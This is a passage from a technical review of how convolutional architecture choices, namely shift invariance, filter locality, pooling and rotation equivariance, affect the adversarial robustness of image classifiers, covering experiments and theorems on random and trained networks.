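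In one dataset, each class consists of $n$ random vectors at right angles to one another. The shifted copies of even one of these vectors span all 2,000 dimensions. The other dataset consists of sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. A shifted sine wave is a weighted sum of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, both of which are already in the class, so shifting adds no new dimensions. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool each network.

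| Data | Network | $n = 50$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors | Convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | Fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves | Convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

With 50 random vectors per class, the fully connected network is more than three times as robust as the convolutional one, but with 50 frequencies, the convolutional network is about twice as robust. Shift invariance can therefore raise or lower a network's robustness, depending on the data.

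The number of dimensions explains why shift invariance reduces robustness so much on the random vectors, but not why the convolutional network does better than the fully connected one on the waves, or why its distance increases when the number of frequencies rises from 100 to 200.

More dimensions might also matter only because they bring the classes closer together. To separate the two effects, Singla and colleagues made a third dataset by adding a component of length $p$ to the random vectors. This component points in one direction for the first class and in another for the second, so a larger $p$ moves the classes apart without changing $n$. They tested only fully connected networks on this dataset.

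The best linear classifier for these data is easy to work out. The two classes come closest at their averages, and the boundary runs halfway between them, at a distance from every example of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p^2 + 1/n}{2}}$$

| $n$ | $p = 0$, measured | $p = 0$, best linear | $p = 0.3$, measured | $p = 0.3$, best linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.181 | 0.224 |
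| 200 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.170 | 0.218 |

When $p$ is 0, going from 50 to 200 vectors per class nearly halves the measured distance, and the formula predicts almost the same drop. When $p$ is 0.3, the extra vectors barely change the distance, again as the formula predicts, although the networks fall short of the best linear boundary. So the gap between the classes predicts robustness better than the number of dimensions does. If this carries over to photographs, shift invariance should reduce robustness to the extent that shifted images of one class come close to shifted images of another. Singla and colleagues call their answer tentative, and these experiments don't measure the gap between classes of photographs.

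### Local filters and high-frequency perturbations

The padding experiment cannot test the effect of locality, because its filters cover the whole image. Caro, Ju and colleagues compared networks with and without local connections, and with and without weight sharing, in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020). They extended the work to five datasets in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (2024).

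Caro and colleagues studied the spatial frequency of the perturbations. A pattern that changes slowly across the image has a low frequency, and one that alternates from pixel to pixel has a high frequency. A filter as wide as the image can respond to only one frequency, but narrower filters respond to a broader range, and a single-pixel filter responds equally to all frequencies. This trade-off is the Fourier uncertainty principle, and Caro and colleagues use it to argue that convolution with small filters pushes a network towards high-frequency features.

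In one test they hid a clue in the images. They drew a faint random pattern for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, restricted it to a band of frequencies, and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network that picks up the pattern can classify the images without looking at anything else. Every network found a low-frequency clue and reached 100% accuracy. The results for the other bands, for networks with three hidden layers and no nonlinearity, were:

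| Layer type | Local | Shared weights | No clue | Medium-frequency clue | High-frequency clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | no | no | 41% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Convolution with image-sized filters | no | yes | 40.1% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | yes | no | 42.2% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Convolution with small filters | yes | yes | 42.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

Weight sharing alone made no difference to how often the network found the high-frequency clue, and locality alone gave a modest gain. With both, the network found the clue almost every time. Removing only one of the two would have made that ingredient seem responsible for nearly the whole effect.

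The adversarial perturbations followed the same pattern. Caro and colleagues computed the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN, this frequency was higher for convolution with small filters than for image-sized filters or locally connected layers. The results differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, probably because these datasets contain little useful high-frequency detail. The researchers also varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Networks with smaller filters had more of their weights' energy at high frequencies, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks.

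None of this shows that local filters make a network easier to fool. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of the images for each of 18 networks, convolutional or not. Ranking the networks by robustness would require a radius small enough for the attack to fail more often. The average lengths of the perturbations were also similar. In Caro and colleagues' units, the average was 22.1 for the nonlinear fully connected network and 24.6 for the one with small convolutional filters. Length is only a rough guide to robustness here, since the attack limited the largest change to a pixel and not the length.

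Vision transformers provide another test of weight sharing. Their first layer applies the same weights to every patch of the image, so it is a convolution whose filter moves one whole patch at a time. Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights instead. The perturbations moved to lower frequencies for all three patch sizes they tried, but the attack still succeeded on at least 99.9% of the images.

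### Average and maximum pooling

Global pooling reduces each feature map (one filter's outputs at all positions) to a single number before the final classification. This gives a network its shift invariance, but the type of pooling can matter too. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that larger feature maps make this number more stable with average pooling but not with max pooling.

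Suppose that noise in the image changes the $N$ entries of a feature map independently, by amounts between $a$ and $b$ that are zero on average. A standard inequality then limits the chance that their average changes by $\gamma$ or more:

$$P(|\text{change of the average}| \ge \gamma) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

For a 4 by 4 map, the average changes by more than $0.34\,(b-a)$ at most 5% of the time. For an 8 by 8 map, the threshold for the same 5% is half as large.

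For the maximum, Xu and colleagues derive the bound $(b-a)\sqrt{\ln\sqrt{2N}}\,/\,\gamma$, which grows with $N$. But this bound is too loose to be useful. For 4 by 4 pooling, it drops below 100% only for changes larger than $1.3\,(b-a)$, and no entry can change by more than $b-a$. The evidence against maximum pooling is therefore experimental.

A more serious limitation of the bound for the average is that an attacker doesn't add random noise. A perturbation that raises every entry by the same amount raises the average by that amount, however large the map is. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is hard to meet in practice.

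Their experiments do use real attacks, and unlike Singla and colleagues, they trained the networks adversarially. They varied the size of the final feature maps in ResNet18, an 18-layer network, by changing the stride, the number of pixels a filter moves between positions. A stride of 2 halves the width and height of the map. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

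| Final feature map | Average pooling: clean | Average pooling: PGD | Maximum pooling: clean | Maximum pooling: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 78.5% | 49.1% | 79.4% | 47.3% |
| 4 × 4 (standard) | 82.6% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 53.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 84.1% | 55.4% | 81.1% | 52.9% |
| 16 × 16 | 82.7% | 55.0% | 78.6% | 50.2% |

The two kinds of pooling perform almost equally at the standard map size, and the gap widens as the maps grow. Some of the gain at 8 × 8 comes from better clean accuracy. The 16 × 16 network is more informative because, with average pooling, its clean accuracy is almost the same as the standard network's, but its accuracy under attack is 1.5 percentage points higher. The smaller strides also change how much of the image affects each unit, so pooling may not account for the whole gain.

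The improvement mostly persists under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. With average pooling, moving from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 maps raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points for seven of eight adversarial training methods. Accuracy for the eighth fell by 0.6 points with its usual settings but rose by 0.9 when Xu and colleagues used the best network saved during training.

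These results don't conflict with the padding experiment. Global averages and global maxima both discard position, so Xu and colleagues compared two approximately shift-invariant designs and didn't test one without shift invariance. Singla and colleagues didn't repeat the padding experiment with adversarial training, so their results don't show whether shift invariance still reduces robustness in networks trained that way.

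### Sharing weights across rotations

If sharing weights across positions can reduce robustness, sharing them across rotations might too. A rotation-equivariant layer applies each filter in several orientations, usually four, so that turning the image by 90 degrees rearranges the outputs predictably. Singla and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Kamath and colleagues, who found that networks, including some with such layers, became less robust when made more rotation invariant.

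Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*. They added rotation-equivariant layers, and layers that process the image at several scales, to convolutional networks with 4 or 10 layers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the most robust of these designs ran ordinary, rotation and scale filters side by side in the first layer. It was more accurate than the plain network under FGSM and PGD attacks, without adversarial training.

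They also built a 10-layer network in which every convolutional layer is rotation equivariant, and compared it on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary convolutional network that had received adversarial training:

| Radius | Equivariant, ordinary training: FGSM | Equivariant, ordinary training: PGD | Plain, adversarial training: FGSM | Plain, adversarial training: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 67.1% | 52.4% | 66.1% | 54.0% |
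| 0.05 | 60.2% | 37.8% | 57.3% | 42.1% |

An accuracy of 52% at a radius of 0.03 would be remarkable for a network trained without adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues' standard ResNet18 achieved about the same accuracy under PGD at almost the same radius, but with adversarial training. The result needs checking with stronger attacks, particularly ones that don't rely on gradients, because misleading gradients can make a network appear this robust when it isn't.

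The other results are less consistent. On CIFAR-10C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 images, the plain network had an average accuracy of 7.3% at a perturbation size of 0.01. The design with rotation and scale filters, the most robust on uncorrupted images, had 3.0%. A design with rotation filters but no scale filters did best, at 13.6%. Applying the rotation layer in sequence with the ordinary layers, instead of side by side, gave 2.8%.

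Wang and colleagues prove that, in a rotation-equivariant network, the gradient of the margin has the same size at all four orientations of an image. This makes the network equally sensitive at each orientation, but it doesn't show that the network is robust, because it could be equally fragile at all of them.

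## Theory of untrained networks: how a perturbation grows through the layers

Every experiment so far tested attacks on trained networks, so its result depended on both what the network had learned and how its units were connected. Before training, the weights are random, so a perturbation's effect depends only on the connections and the scale of the weights. This makes the effect of architecture easier to calculate. The calculation suggests that a small window gives a single unit a large advantage in $\ell_\infty$, but most of that advantage disappears in a whole network.

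### The gain of one unit

Before the nonlinearity, a unit with $k$ inputs computes $\sum_i w_i x_i$. By the same reasoning as for the gradient in the first section, the worst perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ radius $\varepsilon$ changes this sum by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so the unit's $\ell_\infty$ gain is the sum of its absolute weights.

Networks with ReLUs usually start from random weights with mean 0 and variance $2/k$. Dividing by $k$ keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer, and the 2 makes up for the half of the signal that the ReLU removes. The average absolute value of a Gaussian weight is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so the gain is about

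$$k \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi}}$$

If each input changes by a fixed amount, in whichever direction increases the effect on the output, the output of a fully connected unit that reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image changes by 31.6 times that amount. For a unit with a 5 by 5 window, the factor is only 5.6. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, both units have outputs of typical size 1.4. Changing each input by 0.045 is then enough to cancel the output of the fully connected unit, while the 5 by 5 unit requires a change of 0.25.

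This is the simplest argument for locality, but it has two limits. In $\ell_2$ the gain is $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which is about 1.4 for any window size. In $\ell_\infty$ the advantage may last for only one layer, because later convolutional units read a window in every feature map. A 5 by 5 window on 32 feature maps has 800 inputs, which gives a gain of 31.9, slightly more than the fully connected unit's.

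### The gain of one layer

A third limit is that windows overlap, so one pixel affects many units. For example, a 3 by 3 averaging filter has nine weights of 1/9, so its $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt{9/81} = 1/3$. A perturbation of length 1 can therefore change any single output by at most 1/3. But if the perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount, and the filter wraps around at the edges, every output changes by that amount too, so the perturbation of the layer's output also has length 1.

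A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a Euclidean length, and is also its Lipschitz constant in $\ell_2$. For the averaging layer, this norm is exactly 1. It can't be larger because each pixel appears in nine windows, so the layer's norm is at most $\sqrt{9}$ times the filter's norm, which is $1/3$.

Fourier analysis gives the exact spectral norm of a convolution that wraps around. The convolution turns each wave pattern into a wave of the same frequency, multiplied by a factor that depends on the frequency. The spectral norm is the largest absolute value of these factors. On the ring of five inputs from the first section, with $a = b = c = 1/3$, the factors have absolute values 1 for the constant pattern and 0.54 and 0.21 for the two faster waves.

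With several channels, the factor at each frequency becomes a small matrix. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, used this to study random convolutions with weights of variance $1/k$. They bounded the stretch at each frequency separately and then combined the frequencies. Their result requires many channels, with sufficiently more input channels than output channels. Such a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, so it sends some perturbations to zero. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches the remaining perpendicular directions, all lie between two positive constants that don't depend on the size of the image. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. A random fully connected layer behaves similarly. With $k$ inputs, $m < k$ outputs and the same variance, its singular values lie roughly between $1 -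 \sqrt{m/k}$ and $1 + \sqrt{m/k}$. Random weights therefore give a convolutional layer no clear advantage over a fully connected one in $\ell_2$.

### Following the paths through a network

Multiplying the gains of successive layers gives only an upper bound, because the worst perturbation for one layer rarely produces the worst perturbation for the next. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) instead estimated the gradient of the whole network in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They found that its $\ell_1$ norm, which determines the effect of a small $\ell_\infty$ attack, grows like the square root of the number of input values $d$ for both convolutional and fully connected networks.

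The proof writes the gradient of an output with respect to a pixel as a sum over all paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it is off. Because the weights have random signs, the cross-terms between different paths in the squared gradient average to zero, leaving only the sum of the paths' expected squares. Each step into a unit with $k$ inputs multiplies a path's expected square by $2/k$ for the weight and by $1/2$ for the probability that the ReLU is on, for a combined factor of $1/k$.

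In a fully connected network with hidden layers of $n_1$ and $n_2$ units, each pixel has $n_1 n_2$ paths to the output. The expected square of its gradient entry is

$$n_1 n_2 \cdot \frac{1}{d} \cdot \frac{1}{n_1} \cdot \frac{1}{n_2} = \frac{1}{d}$$

and the widths of the layers cancel. A convolutional network has fewer paths, but each has larger weights. To see that these effects also cancel, imagine walking backwards from the output and choosing one of the current unit's $k$ inputs at random at every step. The probability of taking a particular path is the product of its factors $1/k$, which is also the path's expected square. The walk has to end at some pixel, so the expected squares for all the pixels add up to 1. If the connections treat all pixels alike, each pixel gets $1/d$.

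Each gradient entry therefore typically has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. As images grow, the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient stays about constant, while the $\ell_1$ norm grows like $\sqrt{d}$, from about 28 for an MNIST image to about 390 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph (leaving out a constant factor). The constant $\ell_2$ norm gives little protection against changing every pixel by a fixed amount, because the length of that perturbation also grows like $\sqrt{d}$.

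A unit with a 5 by 5 window has a low gain because its output doesn't depend on the other 759 pixels of an MNIST image. The network's final output depends on the whole image, so the advantage of small windows disappears.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The weights have mean 0 and variance $2/k$, and those in different layers are independent.
- Connections that leave the same unit have uncorrelated weights. Weight sharing doesn't violate this, because a unit's connections to different positions use different entries of the filter.
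- Each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights.
- Every pixel has the same kinds of path to the output. This is exact for fully connected networks and nearly so for convolutional ones, where pixels at the edge can appear in fewer windows.

Residual networks fall outside the theorem because some of their connections skip layers and have fixed weights.

Average pooling is an exception to the $\sqrt{d}$ rule. Its weights are fixed at $1/k$, much smaller than the typical size of random weights, $\sqrt{2/k}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that averaging over $a$ units divides the gradient by $\sqrt{a}$, so each 2 by 2 average halves it. Strided convolutions also shrink the feature maps, but their weights are random, so they don't reduce the gradient this way.

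In a test of this prediction with 20 convolutional networks of each type trained on CIFAR-10, those with average pooling were more robust than those with strides or max pooling, at nearly equal accuracy. The benefit was smaller than predicted because training had increased their gradients about tenfold. Even in an untrained network, a smaller gradient increases the distance to the decision boundary only if the margin doesn't shrink in the same proportion.

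### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by studying the distance itself. They considered two-class networks that classify by the sign of a single score, and let the number of units or channels in each hidden layer go to infinity. In this limit, a random network's scores for any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and similar images get similar scores. The architecture determines how quickly the scores of two images become different as the images move apart.

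De Palma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an adversarial perturbation must have a norm at least about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times that of the image, up to logarithmic factors. This holds in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ if the same norm is used for both and the pixel values are of similar size. A perturbation in a random direction is much less likely to change the classification. For a network without pooling, their formula gives at least a 50% chance that the classification stays the same after a step of up to 31% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm in a direction chosen in advance.

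The guarantee against all directions at once is too weak to be useful in practice. For a 784-pixel image with values of size 1, it ensures with 95% probability that the network's answer stays the same if the changes to all pixels add up to less than 0.014, whereas the pixel values themselves add up to 784. De Palma and colleagues say that the constants are not sharp, and the useful part of the result is how the distance scales with $d$.

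In this guarantee, the architecture matters only through the factor

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{\text{positions in the input}}{\text{positions just before the final fully connected layers}}}$$

by which the guaranteed distance shrinks. Filter size and weight sharing have no effect, and $M$ is 1 for a fully connected network and for a convolutional one that keeps all its positions. Global pooling of 28 by 28 positions makes $M$ equal to 28.

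A weaker guarantee need not mean a less robust network, so this result does not necessarily contradict the benefit of average pooling. To bound the effect of pooling, De Palma and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the changes at all positions add up. They don't take into account that the signal at those positions can add up too, which would increase the margin.

Experiments tested the scaling on four designs with random weights: a small residual network, a plain convolutional network, a LeNet-style network with average pooling, and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units. For each input size, they attacked 200 random networks at 10 random images each, using several attacks per norm and keeping the smallest successful perturbation. The size of these perturbations scaled as predicted for all four designs, even though the networks had finite width.

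Other theorems give an upper limit on the distance. Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved one in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* for fully connected networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. When the image is scaled to length $\sqrt{d}$, so that its pixel values have a typical size of 1, the score of a random network is at most about $\sqrt{\ln d}$, while the gradient's length stays above some constant throughout the neighbourhood of the image. Following the gradient over a distance of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$ is therefore enough to change the sign of the score.

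The hard part is showing that the gradient can't vanish nearby as ReLUs switch off. Narrowing layers keep it from vanishing because each has so many more inputs than outputs that the inputs still active can move the outputs in every direction.

Some earlier theories attribute adversarial examples to the data. For example, if images were spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any classifier that divided them into classes of reasonable size would have adversarial examples. Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of images, including those on which some other classifier would be robust. They consider the case where a robust classifier exists more relevant, since people classify images without being fooled in this way. Later work by other researchers removed the theorem's requirement that the layers get narrower.

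Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, used a geometric argument to extend the results to convolutional networks. If the input has $c$ channels, each position holds a vector of $c$ numbers, and all these vectors can be rotated in the same way. Random Gaussian filters have no preferred direction, so a random network is as likely to give a positive score to the rotated input as to the original. One can therefore study a fixed network on a randomly rotated input instead of a random network on a fixed input.

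The rotated copies fall into two groups, those with positive scores and those with negative scores. If the activation function satisfies $\sigma(-x) = -\sigma(x)$ and $c$ is even, the two groups are equally large, because negating every vector is then a rotation and reverses the sign of the score. For ReLU networks of constant depth, Daniely shows that the smaller group nearly always contains at least a fraction $1/\ln c$ of the copies.

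The last step uses an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how much of a set can lie far from the rest of the space. On a high-dimensional sphere, for example, nearly all points lie close to the equator, and so to both hemispheres. Rotations behave similarly when $c$ is large, so almost every rotated copy lies close to one copy with a positive score and another with a negative score. The one whose score has the opposite sign to that of the rotated copy is an adversarial example.

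This proof puts no upper limit on the width, but it doesn't provide a way to find the adversarial example. Its bound on the distance to that example is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{c}$ in the worst case, where $c$ counts only the channels and not the positions. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the bound is larger than the norm of the image.

Daniely and Mehalel replaced $c$ with the total number of input values and showed that a single gradient step is enough. For an input with 64 channels and 1,024 positions, this reduces the scale of the distance from 1/8 of the input's length to 1/256. Their proof again shows that the score is small and that the gradient is large and nearly constant close to the input. The gradient can't change too quickly because there is a bound on how far a random convolution can stretch its input.

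| Theorem | Networks | Main conditions | Distance in $\ell_2$, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | Both kinds | Infinite width, no heavy pooling | At least $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ |
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected | ReLU, constant depth, narrowing layers | At most $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ |
| Daniely | Convolutional | ReLU with constant depth, many channels | At most $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{c}$ |
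| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional | Smooth activation, constant depth, many channels, limited growth in width | At most $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ |

The conditions differ too much to combine the rows into one theorem, but the lower and upper limits agree on the scale $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ for both kinds of network. The newest result is still far from applying to practical image classifiers. With the constants in its proof, a four-layer network on 1,024 positions would need about 1,800 channels in every layer, including the input, before the gradient bound had any chance of holding. The result also excludes the ReLU itself, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it.

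### From random weights to trained ones

On MNIST, the scale $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.036. In the DeepFool study, the relative $\ell_2$ distances for LeNet and the fully connected network were within a factor of six of this value and less than a factor of two apart. Theorems that don't specify constants or logarithmic factors can't predict or rule out such a small difference between the two networks. But they make it unlikely that convolution alone changes how robustness scales with image size.

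Training could change the scaling, since trained weights are neither random nor independent. De Palma and colleagues trained their residual network to separate odd from even digits on MNIST, and half of the CIFAR-10 classes from the other half. Compared with the random networks, the typical distance to the boundary hardly changed for real digits but fell to roughly a third on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the simpler layout of the digits makes it easier to keep them away from the boundary, and that the CIFAR-10 networks had overfitted, with 98.8% accuracy on training images and 82.5% on test images.

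Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the effect of image size more directly. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained convolutional networks of similar structure and equal weight count at each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but after ordinary training the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient grew like $\sqrt{d}$ and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this growth. When it was strong enough to remove the growth, accuracy began to fall.

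The same experiments suggest why a result about random weights might still be relevant after training. During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but increased on the test images, and the difference between the two grew like $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suspect that networks become less sensitive near the images they have seen and return to roughly their initial behaviour elsewhere, but they tested this only on convolutional networks. A fully connected network could start with the same scaling and end up with a different sensitivity if training favours different solutions for it (a preference known as implicit bias).

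## Theory of trained networks: what training selects

Many functions usually fit the same training data, and the training procedure determines which one a network learns. For linear networks, one can work out this choice exactly, and it favours the fully connected design when robustness is measured in $\ell_2$. The best theoretical argument for convolution is that it learns image-like tasks from far fewer examples, but the theorems behind it concern clean accuracy. On a simple task where one can calculate both clean accuracy and robustness, learning from fewer examples doesn't make the network robust.

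### Two linear networks trained on the same data

A linear network has no nonlinear function between its layers, so however many layers it has, it computes a single weighted sum $w \cdot x$. The sign of the sum gives the class. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared two such networks. One is fully connected. The other has $L - 1$ convolutional layers, with filters that are as wide as the input and wrap around at the edges, followed by a fully connected layer with one output. Both networks can represent every possible $w$, so any difference between them must come from training.

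Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some $w$ gives every training example a score with the right sign. Usually infinitely many do. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On separable data it can always lower the loss further by making $w$ longer, so $w$ grows without limit, and the final classifier depends only on the direction in which it grows. Let $y_i$ be $1$ or $-1$ according to the class of example $x_i$. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the two networks solve different problems under the same constraint, $y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1$ for every example:

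$$\text{fully connected: minimise } \|w\|_2 \qquad\qquad \text{convolutional: minimise } \sum_k |\hat{w}_k|^{2/L}$$

Here $\hat{w}_k$ is a Fourier coefficient of $w$, the amount of the $k$-th wave pattern in $w$. At any depth, the fully connected solution is the boundary with the greatest Euclidean distance to the nearest training example. The convolutional solution uses few frequencies, and this tendency becomes stronger with depth.

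The reason is easiest to see with two layers. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small sum of squared weights. A convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients, so $\hat{w}_k = u_k v_k$, where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the coefficients of the two layers. For a given $|\hat{w}_k|$, the sum $|u_k|^2 + |v_k|^2$ is smallest when both factors have size $\sqrt{|\hat{w}_k|}$, and it then equals $2|\hat{w}_k|$. The total over all frequencies is $2\sum_k |\hat{w}_k|$, which is smallest when $w$ uses only a few useful frequencies. In a fully connected network, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces the same $w$ is $2\|w\|_2$, which does not favour any set of frequencies.

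The theorem assumes that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. For the convolutional network, it also assumes that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge. Yun and colleagues later weakened the convergence assumptions.

### An example with four pixels

Let the training data be $x = (2, 1, 0, 1)$ in one class and $-x$ in the other. The fully connected network ends up with $w$ pointing along $x$, so the boundary is perpendicular to $x$ and its distance from $x$ is $\|x\| = \sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$.

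For the two-layer convolutional network we need the Fourier coefficients of $x$, which are again 2, 1, 0 and 1 with the usual scaling by $1/\sqrt{4}$. The first belongs to the constant pattern and equals half the sum of the pixels. The constraint is therefore $2\hat{w}_0 + \hat{w}_1 + \hat{w}_3 \ge 1$. The coefficients with the smallest total size that satisfy it use only $\hat{w}_0$, since each unit of it contributes twice as much as a unit of the others. This gives $w = (\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, a classifier that depends only on total brightness. Subtracting 1 from every pixel brings the total to zero, so the boundary is at a distance of 2.

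The theorem is weaker for networks with three or more layers. The penalty is no longer convex, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that training reaches a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. For three layers, total brightness is still a stationary point, but so is $w = (\tfrac12, 0, -\tfrac12, 0)$, whose boundary is only 1.41 from $x$.

### Which attack each solution resists best

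The fully connected network maximises the $\ell_2$ distance between the boundary and the nearest training example, so the convolutional network cannot be more robust in $\ell_2$, at least for that nearest example. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, found the attack against which the convolutional network has the same advantage. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary in any norm is $|w \cdot x|$ divided by the dual norm of $w$, so the classifier with the smallest dual norm is the most robust. Two-layer convolutional networks minimise $\sum_k |\hat{w}_k|$, where the $\hat{w}_k$ are the Fourier coefficients of $w$. The corresponding attack, called a Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ attack in the paper, may change every Fourier coefficient of the image by up to $\varepsilon$.

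The ordinary $\ell_\infty$ norm favours neither network in general. The table gives the distances for the example above and for a second pair, $x = (5, 1, -3, 1)$ and its negative. On the second pair, the convolutional network uses the wave $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ instead of the brightness.

| Norm | $(2,1,0,1)$: fully connected | $(2,1,0,1)$: convolutional | $(5,1,-3,1)$: fully connected | $(5,1,-3,1)$: convolutional |
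|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 2.45 | 2 | 6 | 5.66 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1.5 | 1 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ | 1.5 | 2 | 3.6 | 4 |

The training algorithm can matter more than the architecture. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads a linear classifier to the solution that is most robust in $\ell_\infty$. On $(2, 1, 0, 1)$, that solution uses only the first pixel and has an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 2, which is larger than the distance for either network trained by gradient descent.

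Faghri and colleagues confirmed these predictions on artificial separable data, although the convolutional network approached its solution slowly. They also tried the Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ attack on the leading robust CIFAR-10 classifiers of 2021, and at a radius of 20/255 it eliminated nearly all of their accuracy.

The theory is hard to apply to such networks for two reasons. It describes distances from training examples, which can differ from distances from new images. It also covers only linear networks with one output and full-width filters. According to Gunasekar and colleagues, even a two-layer fully connected network has a different preference from a one-layer network when there are several outputs. They expect real convolutional networks to keep some preference for few frequencies. On CIFAR-10, Caro and colleagues found sparser frequency spectra in networks with full-width filters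 than in fully connected networks, with or without nonlinearities, but smaller filters changed the preference.

### A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only brightness

On $(2, 1, 0, 1)$, the convolutional network used total brightness because, of the available options, it had the smallest penalty. A linear classifier that must put every shifted copy of an image in the same class can use only total brightness, which Singla and colleagues prove by averaging over shifts.

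Take a $w$ of length 1 that gives every shift of every image in one class a higher score than every shift of every image in the other. Over all $d$ shifts of an image $x$, each weight meets each pixel exactly once, so the average score is

$$\frac{1}{d} \left(\sum_i w_i\right)\left(\sum_i x_i\right)$$

The averages must be in the same order as the scores, and they depend on the image only through its total brightness. Every image in one class must therefore be brighter in total than every image in the other. If the two classes' ranges of total brightness overlap, no linear classifier can separate all the shifted copies.

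The same average shows which $w$ is best. The margin, here the gap that the classifier leaves between the classes, can't be larger than the gap between the average scores. If the closest two images from opposite classes differ by $B$ in total brightness, that gap is

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i w_i\right|}{\sqrt{d}} \cdot \frac{B}{\sqrt{d}}$$

When $w$ has length 1, the first factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when all the weights are equal. Equal weights also give an image the same score however it is shifted, so the classifier achieves the full gap. The largest possible margin is therefore $B/\sqrt{d}$.

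The white-dot and black-dot images from the earlier experiments have 784 pixels and differ only at one pixel, by 2. A linear classifier without shift invariance can achieve a margin of 2. The images' total brightnesses are 1 and −1, so shift invariance reduces the margin to $2/\sqrt{784} = 0.071$, twice the distance of 0.036 found earlier. For 224 by 224 greyscale images, the margin would be 0.009.

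This theorem doesn't apply to nonlinear networks. A shift-invariant nonlinear network can tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one of the same size, which no shift-invariant linear classifier can do because the two are equally bright. But Singla and colleagues also prove that two kinds of infinitely wide ReLU network become linear classifiers when trained on only one image $x$ and its negative.

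As its width goes to infinity, a network trained with a squared loss scores a new image $z$ by comparing it with each training image through a fixed similarity function $k$, called the neural tangent kernel. With training images $x$ and $-x$, the score is proportional to $k(z, x) - k(z, -x)$. For a two-layer fully connected network, the nonlinear parts of the two terms cancel, leaving a score proportional to $z \cdot x$. The decision boundary is therefore perpendicular to $x$, as for the linear network, and its distance from $x$ doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

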